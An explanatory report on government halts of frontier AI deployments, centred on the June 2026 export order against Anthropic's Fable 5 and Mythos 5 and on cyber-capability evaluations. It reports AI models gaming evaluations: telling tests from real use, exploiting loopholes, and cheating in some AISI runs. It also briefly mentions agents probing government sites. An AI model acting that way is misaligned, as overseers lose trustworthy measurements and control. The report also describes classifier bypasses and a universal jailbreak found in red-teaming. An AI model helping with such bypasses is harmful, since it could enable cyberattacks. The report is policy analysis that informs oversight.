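# When and how a government should halt the deployment of a dangerous AI system

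## What it means to halt a deployment

A halt to the deployment of an AI system is a binding act that delays, restricts, suspends or reverses its availability. Regulators have long held such powers over aircraft and chemical plants. Halting the most capable AI models is a new practice, and it relies mostly on laws written for other purposes. The United States government used export controls to take two models of the American developer Anthropic offline in June 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machinery, points out that no law written for AI gave the government that power.

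### Frontier models and the forms of deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes every few months, so a legislator could not use the term as it stands. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal for withdrawing faulty models, borrows a definition that depends on whether there is good reason to think a model could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition came with a warning, which the paper repeats, that binding rules would need something much more precise.

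A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Who holds the weights determines what a government can still stop. Deployment means making the model available for use, and it takes four forms.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff, before or without any outside release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes this stage from research in sealed environments and from external deployment, with different safeguards at each. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that insiders could misuse an unreleased model or that it could leak to adversaries. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists, so the priorities in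 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* include ways to alert authorities to internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds.

A company can also limit a model to selected partners. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, was made available to anyone through an app or a programming interface. In both cases the weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can tighten a filter, close an account or shut down the service.

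Open-weight models are different because anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. People often call such models open source, although most developers keep back the training code and data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain why nobody can undo such a release. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, which hinders casual misuse, but a motivated person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a repaired version. Built-in safeguards offer weak protection after release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge.

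A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot recall them after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button", so a halt can be fully effective only if it comes before release. The problem is less severe for the largest models, which take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

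### The range of halts

The measures below are ordered from mildest to strongest. Governments have so far issued few binding orders against frontier models, so several examples are steps a company took on its own or at a government's request.

- Delay before release: the developer holds back a finished model. OpenAI put off GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 at the American government's request, under protest, as Perez recounts.
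- Staged release: a few vetted users get access first, and the circle widens in steps. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to security partners, then opened it more broadly, and published the weights last.
- Restriction of one capability or one group of users: the rest of the service carries on. Anthropic put classifiers on Fable 5, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge harmful, and sent blocked requests to a weaker model.
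- Suspension: use stops for a time, with a return in view. The June 2026 order barred only foreign nationals from the two Anthropic models, but the company could not check nationality in real time and cut off everyone until it could restore access, which for Fable 5 took until July 1.
- Recall: the developer withdraws a model that is already in use. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because of fabricated answers.
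- Shutdown of a running system: the operator cuts off the computation itself. OpenAI has a mechanism that stops the model output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

A developer can restrict a model without withdrawing it entirely. O'Brien and colleagues list measures such as blocking named users, capping the number of requests per hour, shortening the text a model can process at once, and barring it from using other software. The most severe measures on their list are cutting the power, destroying the model, and banning its return until an independent review approves it. They wanted many smaller options because a full withdrawal breaks the products that other firms have built on a model, which in some industries could lead to deaths. Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because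 hardly anything depended on them yet. They conceded that most of these measures can't be enforced once a model's weights are public.

The list is ordered by how much use each measure takes away, not by how difficult it is. Excluding one group of users can be harder than excluding all of them, as Anthropic found. Agents are AI systems that act through software tools. Perez observes that a model's output becomes an action only when an ordinary program carries it out, so revoking that program's passwords will stop the action whatever the model produces. But a large agentic system runs in several places, and stopping it in one may leave the others working.

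### Pauses in training, "not yet" and bans

Halting a deployment means taking a released model out of use, though its developer may go on training the successor. This differs from a training pause, which leaves every released model in service. OpenAI has paused training more than once. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes one pause, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes another. The companies prefer to call slowing down "pacing", and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping. In Perez's reading, the pacing proposals address how fast capabilities grow but not how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

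Development and deployment partly overlap. Models under development now act as agents during training and testing, and OpenAI built its 35-second stop for research jobs, which customers never see.

A conditional halt, or "not yet," differs from a ban because it sets terms for release, such as passing a test, repairing a safeguard or completing a review. Companies' own safety policies are supposed to work this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the ideal form of such a policy as a pair of thresholds. When a measure of risk reaches a certain level, a measure of the protections must reach a matching level, and if the company can't achieve that, it pauses development or deployment until it can. A company might decide that once a model can break into well-defended networks unaided, the company's classifiers must block a fixed share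 of attempts to make it do so.

Companies' actual policies are looser. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of them on 65 criteria, and the best scored 34%. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing, and often left unclear who had the final say. An outsider reading such a policy cannot tell when the conditions for starting or ending a pause have been met.

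A fixed delay ends on a set day whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Z.ai announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Toner thinks pacing should mean enough time to meet a safety bar, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The framework by Tse and colleagues, developed jointly by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, also ties release to a result. A model that crosses one of its "red lines" stays unreleased pending re-evaluation, while tolerable risks call for staged or restricted access.

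Conditions can also be too strict. A condition that no developer could ever meet is effectively a ban. For example, an order that allowed release only once nobody could get around a model's safeguards would be a ban if Anthropic is right that this is probably impossible for any model.

### Safeguards, tests and marginal risk

Safeguards are the measures that keep a deployed model from being used for harm, so users may not be able to get a model to do everything it is capable of. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, place classifiers around it, and monitor use for suspicious patterns. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the trade-off in setting a classifier. Because the classifier will make some errors, the company has it block some requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer attacks through but also blocks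 more routine programming work.

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks get past only the safety margin and unlock nothing dangerous, others unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. A regulator therefore can't conclude much from the news that someone has jailbroken a model. However, this classification comes from Anthropic, which has a product to defend and acknowledges that the industry has no agreed scale of severity.

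Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A high score is good evidence that a model has the capability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment. Open-weight models need a harsher test in which testers retrain the model to cause harm, because anyone who downloads it can do the same.

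Even a proven capability may not matter much if everyone already has it. Marginal risk is the risk a deployment adds beyond that from existing tools. If a free model can find the same software flaws as a deployed one, withdrawing the deployed model protects almost nobody. Judging deployments by marginal risk is sensible but easy to abuse, because every release raises the baseline for the next. If a regulator tolerates any model that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious attack, ten such models in a row would each pass and together add about ten points. Bengio and colleagues make the same objection in general terms and add that marginal risk is hard to estimate, since it depends on how people will use a system after its release.

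### The parties and the questions

The developer knows most about its model, can usually shut it down, and earns money while it runs. Outside evaluators can test the model but have no power to issue orders. In the United States, the main public evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Government agencies give the orders, within the powers their statutes grant. The Commerce Department, for example, can send a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that a given export now needs a licence. Courts review such orders and can sometimes issue their own. Users lose the service when a deployment is halted, and some of them are the first to notice a problem.

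People disagree about how much say government and AI companies should each have. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that whoever regulates the companies must be separate from them, and that authority belongs with government. Toner would give neither side full control, and wants a technically capable agency backed by outside audits and legal liability.

A new statute giving someone clear authority to halt AI systems would probably fix only part of the problem, because the technical means to stop them can also be missing. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly clear legal or institutional authority for informational and economic harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms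 and for agents. Judgements about what could have happened are uncertain, especially when a machine makes them, but this split is plausible.

Any power to halt has to answer five questions:

- On what ground? A ground for halting is the kind of fact that is said to justify a halt. The main candidates are a capability for autonomous cyberattack, broken safeguards, and loss of control, meaning that a model acts against its developer's or operator's intentions in a way they cannot reliably stop or correct.
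- On what evidence, and whose? A company's test results, a rival's report and an agency's secret assessment may point in different directions.
- By whom? Someone must have the authority to give the order, and someone else the authority to overturn it.
- How do they carry it out? The answer for a hosted service is of little use against weights on a hundred thousand private computers.
- Until when? Lawmakers have neglected this one most. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and none gives a complete account of when operation may resume.

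## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The order of June 12, 2026 covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products built on the same model. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. According to Anthropic, the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so who could use that skill depended on the safeguards.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

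On Fable 5, the public version, the classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered those requests instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic gave it to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it had started in April to let selected organisations find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. A Glasswing member could ask Mythos 5 for a working exploit against its own product, whereas Opus 4.8 was supposed to answer if a Fable 5 user made the same request.

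Anthropic was fairly open about the limits of these safeguards in its launch announcement. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short first test. The company aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and expensive to find, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to trace attacks.

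### Distrust before the release

American officials were already worried about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Fortune's reconstruction of the affair, describes a dispute over the Glasswing membership. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

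Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House first threatened export controls at that point, a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the telecommunications firm without needing a threat. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

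It remains unclear whether the government agreed to the release of Fable 5. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given officials the release date several times and that they did not object. Anthropic has gone further and claimed explicit approval. An administration official complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic did know, and it had said so publicly on the day of the launch.

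### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. In the days after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers testing the model got it to do security work that its classifiers should have blocked. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read their paper at Anthropic's request. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it carried out a closely related defensive task, and the researchers turned the results into test scripts through several manual steps. Anthropic later confirmed that the model had identified a number of flaws and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one.

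Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy happened to mention it on a White House call about something else, and that officials there suggested contacting Bessent. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) instead quotes a person who says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called officials.

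The White House asked the NSA to review the finding. The agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, as Wired reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). On Friday morning, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and national cyber director Sean Cairncross met to discuss what to do.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which the caller did not describe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow and posed much less risk than a universal jailbreak. Cai and Haslett report that the officials were not persuaded because they believed the NSA had given them proof.

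At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before the company could give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not tell its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5.

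A US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) suggests that the total shutdown was deliberate. Lutnick had acted at President Trump's direction, according to the official. When Amodei realised that the letter meant taking the models offline, he called back that evening, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the rule about foreign nationals was a legal means of withdrawing the models from Americans too.

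### The government's reasons

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later. Lutnick gave no reason for the order in it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted nationals of every country and did not identify any military intelligence use of the models. Officials gave at least three reasons elsewhere, mostly anonymously.

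David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (post summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan, 2026).

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were no threat to national security because none surpassed the level of capability set by Mythos. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration, to make sure the government's own security was strong enough.

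The White House also acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, could not establish which group it was or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

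Each reason would call for a different remedy. Anthropic could repair a classifier within weeks, but it could do little about the government's defences. Suspected Chinese access would require a check of the customer list. In his letter, Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice" and did not tell the company which problem it had to solve.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau and had joined some of the June 12 calls, gave the fullest on-the-record statement in July testimony to a House committee, reported by S&P Global (2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns. Other departments did not formally review the order, and Kessler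 said the law did not require them to.

Kessler's claim is plausible but hard to check. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter, so any test of this bypass before the order must have been quick. A broader evaluation could have started earlier, since the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, but that could have been before or after the order.

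### Anthropic's reply and its comparison tests

Anthropic complied with the order and objected to it the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer the same way. But it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process.

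Anthropic published the main evidence for its position on June 30: the results of running weaker models on the material from Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had identified. Every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of the one exploit. It listed eight, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models.

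This is the right kind of comparison for judging marginal risk. If the results hold, attackers could still have got everything in Amazon's report from other models during the shutdown. But Anthropic chose the models and judged the outputs itself. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had extracted, and those researchers had worked with known or planted flaws. Weaker models' success on those flaws doesn't show whether the same technique would have let a user find the harder flaws that only a model like Mythos can find. Anthropic responds that the technique reached only into the classifiers' safety margin.

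The company's June 12 statement did not mention an exploit, but its later post did. Moussouris describes the output as scripts for testing patches. Such a script often has to try to trigger the flaw the patch is meant to fix, so both descriptions may fit the same code.

Other security specialists supported Anthropic. Moussouris concluded that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Dozens of practitioners signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They wrote that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories use rival models every day, so the letter is useful evidence about what those models can do. It is weaker evidence about Amazon's finding, because Moussouris appears to have been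 the only outside expert to have read the paper.

### The terms of return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington within two days. Herrera and Nolan report that the first talks ended on Tuesday, June 16 without agreement, and cite press accounts that officials were demanding guardrails nobody could bypass. Many experts think no developer can currently build such guardrails. The talks then became more technical, and Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. The US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found the company's first changes inadequate, and Anthropic had to make further fixes.

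Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

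On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that an export will reach someone who should not have it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, but Anthropic was still working with the government on readmitting other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

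The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure does not measure resistance to other techniques. The classifier also flags more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging and sends them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining within days about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions in basic biology. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and the extra false alarms partly support that prediction.

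Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI rejected the first changes. Neither account comes from CAISI, and both could be true if the safeguards were excellent by the industry's standards but still fell short of what the government wanted.

The company also made four commitments to the government:

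- It will give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with testing.
- It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards for testing, and send its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
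- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers, alongside a scale for grading jailbreaks that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

Anthropic presented these partly as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. Its post set no deadline or penalty for any of them. Lutnick's letter of June 26 referred to a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but gave no details.

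### Precaution, misunderstanding or retaliation

Administration officials describe the order as a precaution, and told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. The NSA's opinion and the British institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak support their account. Anthropic's own warnings also made the concern easier to believe. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a government will eventually agree with a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

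The earlier quarrel over Glasswing membership is a better explanation for the scope of the order than the bypass alone. Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity safeguards to bypass, so Amazon's finding was no reason to take it away from vetted users. The quarrel would also explain why Mythos 5 could return before Fable 5, once the government had approved a list of users.

Anthropic called the affair a "misunderstanding". The short deadline and lack of detail make that understandable, and Axios' sources on the administration's side also blamed poor communication. But Amodei had argued the company's case to senior officials in three calls before the letter arrived, and they had rejected it. By then the two sides disagreed about how much danger a narrow bypass revealed. They also disagree about what Amodei said. Sacks alleges that he refused to fix the problem, while a source close to Anthropic denies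 that the company refused. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with the government's thinking says the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the matter seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. By this account, officials would have accepted a milder step, and the company's attitude counted against it.

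Some observers suspected the order was retaliation, though several did not go so far as to say it was. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Sacks had publicly attacked the company for months. The order named only Anthropic, and one official told Axios, "They screwed us." Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to the company raised serious questions about the motive for the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also found the motive hard to judge.

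Sacks and a White House official both deny any link to the Pentagon dispute. Their denials are weak evidence, but other facts also suggest that the order was not a plan to punish the company. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, and Bessent, who received it, had worked to repair relations between the company and the White House. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days. Officials most likely had a real security concern and acted on it unusually fast because they no longer trusted the company. Whether the concern was justified depends largely on the NSA's review, which the public knows only through anonymous accounts.

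## Autonomous cyberattack capability as a ground for halting

One administration official defended the June order by saying that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. On this view, the government may hold a model back because of what it can do, even if nobody has broken its safeguards. The capability at issue is autonomous cyberattack, or breaking into computer systems without a person guiding each step.

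### Degrees of capability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner has forbidden. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Security specialists call a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. What a model can do with flaws ranges from harmless to dangerous:

- Explaining a flaw: the model describes why a piece of code is unsafe, much as a textbook would.
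- Finding new flaws: the model searches code that people believe to be sound and discovers a mistake.
- Writing a working exploit: the model turns a mistake that may only crash a program into a way of controlling it. This often takes several further steps, such as learning to read and then overwrite the program's memory.
- Carrying out an attack: the model gets into a network, collects passwords, moves from machine to machine and reaches its target, with no person choosing the steps.

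A halt based only on a model's ability to find flaws would be hard to defend, since companies routinely pay people to find them. Anthropic classed requests to find flaws in Fable 5's safeguards as ambiguous and requests to build a chain of exploits as clearly harmful, though it blocked both. The case for a halt becomes serious when a model can write exploits for zero-days or complete whole attacks. Autonomy adds to the danger because skilled attackers are scarce. A criminal group with three good hackers can run only a few operations at once, but with an autonomous model it could run as many as it can pay for.

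### Measurement, from single tasks to networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at these tasks 73% of the time.

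AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. AISI cannot tell by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

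Real attacks can take dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later version finished the attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts.

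In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights its developer, Moonshot AI, was about to release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them completed the attack seven times in ten.

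Evaluators test whether models can write exploits for real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs scripts on web pages. The model gets the patch for each flaw and earns credit for up to 16 milestones on the way to running arbitrary code. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers, goes further by testing them on current products in which nobody has planted a flaw.

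The table compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists OpenAI's scores, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browsers' script engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
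| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8 | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI's update | Exploit V8 flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in browsers, operating systems and other software | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| FrontierCyber | Break into current software and devices | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
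| CyScenarioBench | Carry out attacks with many stages | 59% | 27% |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench came partly from memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used it instead. OpenAI therefore built the updated version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra's score fell to 39%. Astra still discovered two zero-days during the updated test and used them in its exploits.

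OpenAI's own experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both well protected. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

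These results are strong evidence that a leading model can find and exploit flaws in real software on its own. There is much less evidence about defended networks. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms. In Irregular's tests, Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%), and it did not succeed against any fully hardened target. Evaluators also have to check how a model reached its answer before they count it, because models try to cheat. The Decoder reports that AISI caught Mythos Preview doing so in 7.8% of test runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%.

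Other problems make models look weaker than they are. AISI limits each attempt on its ranges to 100 million tokens (word fragments), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker with more money could get further. The later version of Mythos Preview also did twice as well on The Last Ones as the first, under the same product name, so a regulator who cleared a model in April could be wrong about it by May.

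### Company thresholds and what they hold back

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical threshold for cyber capability. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only the goal.

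A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. The definition is more concrete than most, but the terms "many" and "well-protected" leave OpenAI a lot of room for judgement.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the threshold if it can make high-impact cyberattacks about ten times cheaper. The company committed to making such a model generally available only after an internal body had approved a written case for its safeguards. A cost threshold is closer to what matters to an attacker, but it is harder to test because someone has to estimate what the attack would have cost without the model.

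Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first safety policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. The security blog rud.is (2026) points out that offensive cyber is not one of the policy's four threat models, although it accounts for more of the changes in Anthropic's August risk report than anything else.

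This is odd, because the company wants lawmakers to treat offensive cyber operations as a catastrophic risk, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has held a model back without a threshold and can do so again, but outsiders can't predict when it will.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly restrict particular uses of a model instead of withholding the model itself. Anthropic did this with Fable 5. On the public version of Astra, OpenAI blocks large-scale automated searches for flaws and help with chaining exploits together. Vetted users can apply for wider access through a programme called Daybreak.

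In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is real) under ordinary safeguards, and 92% for users with Daybreak Blue, the level of access meant for defenders. Even with that access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

### Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. According to Perez, the company first gave it to roughly fifty Project Glasswing partners to give them a head start on attackers.

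The head start was short because OpenAI soon offered the public GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. The Decoder took this as a sign that Anthropic's restriction had been unnecessary. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but AISI's researchers developed a universal jailbreak for its cyber protections in six hours.

Anthropic's decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic could not have known in early April how a rival's model would perform, and the later version of Mythos Preview was clearly stronger than GPT-5.5 on both ranges. But a company acting alone could keep this capability from the public for only a few weeks.

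OpenAI used a written threshold to decide how to handle Astra. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The company tightened security around the model's weights, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

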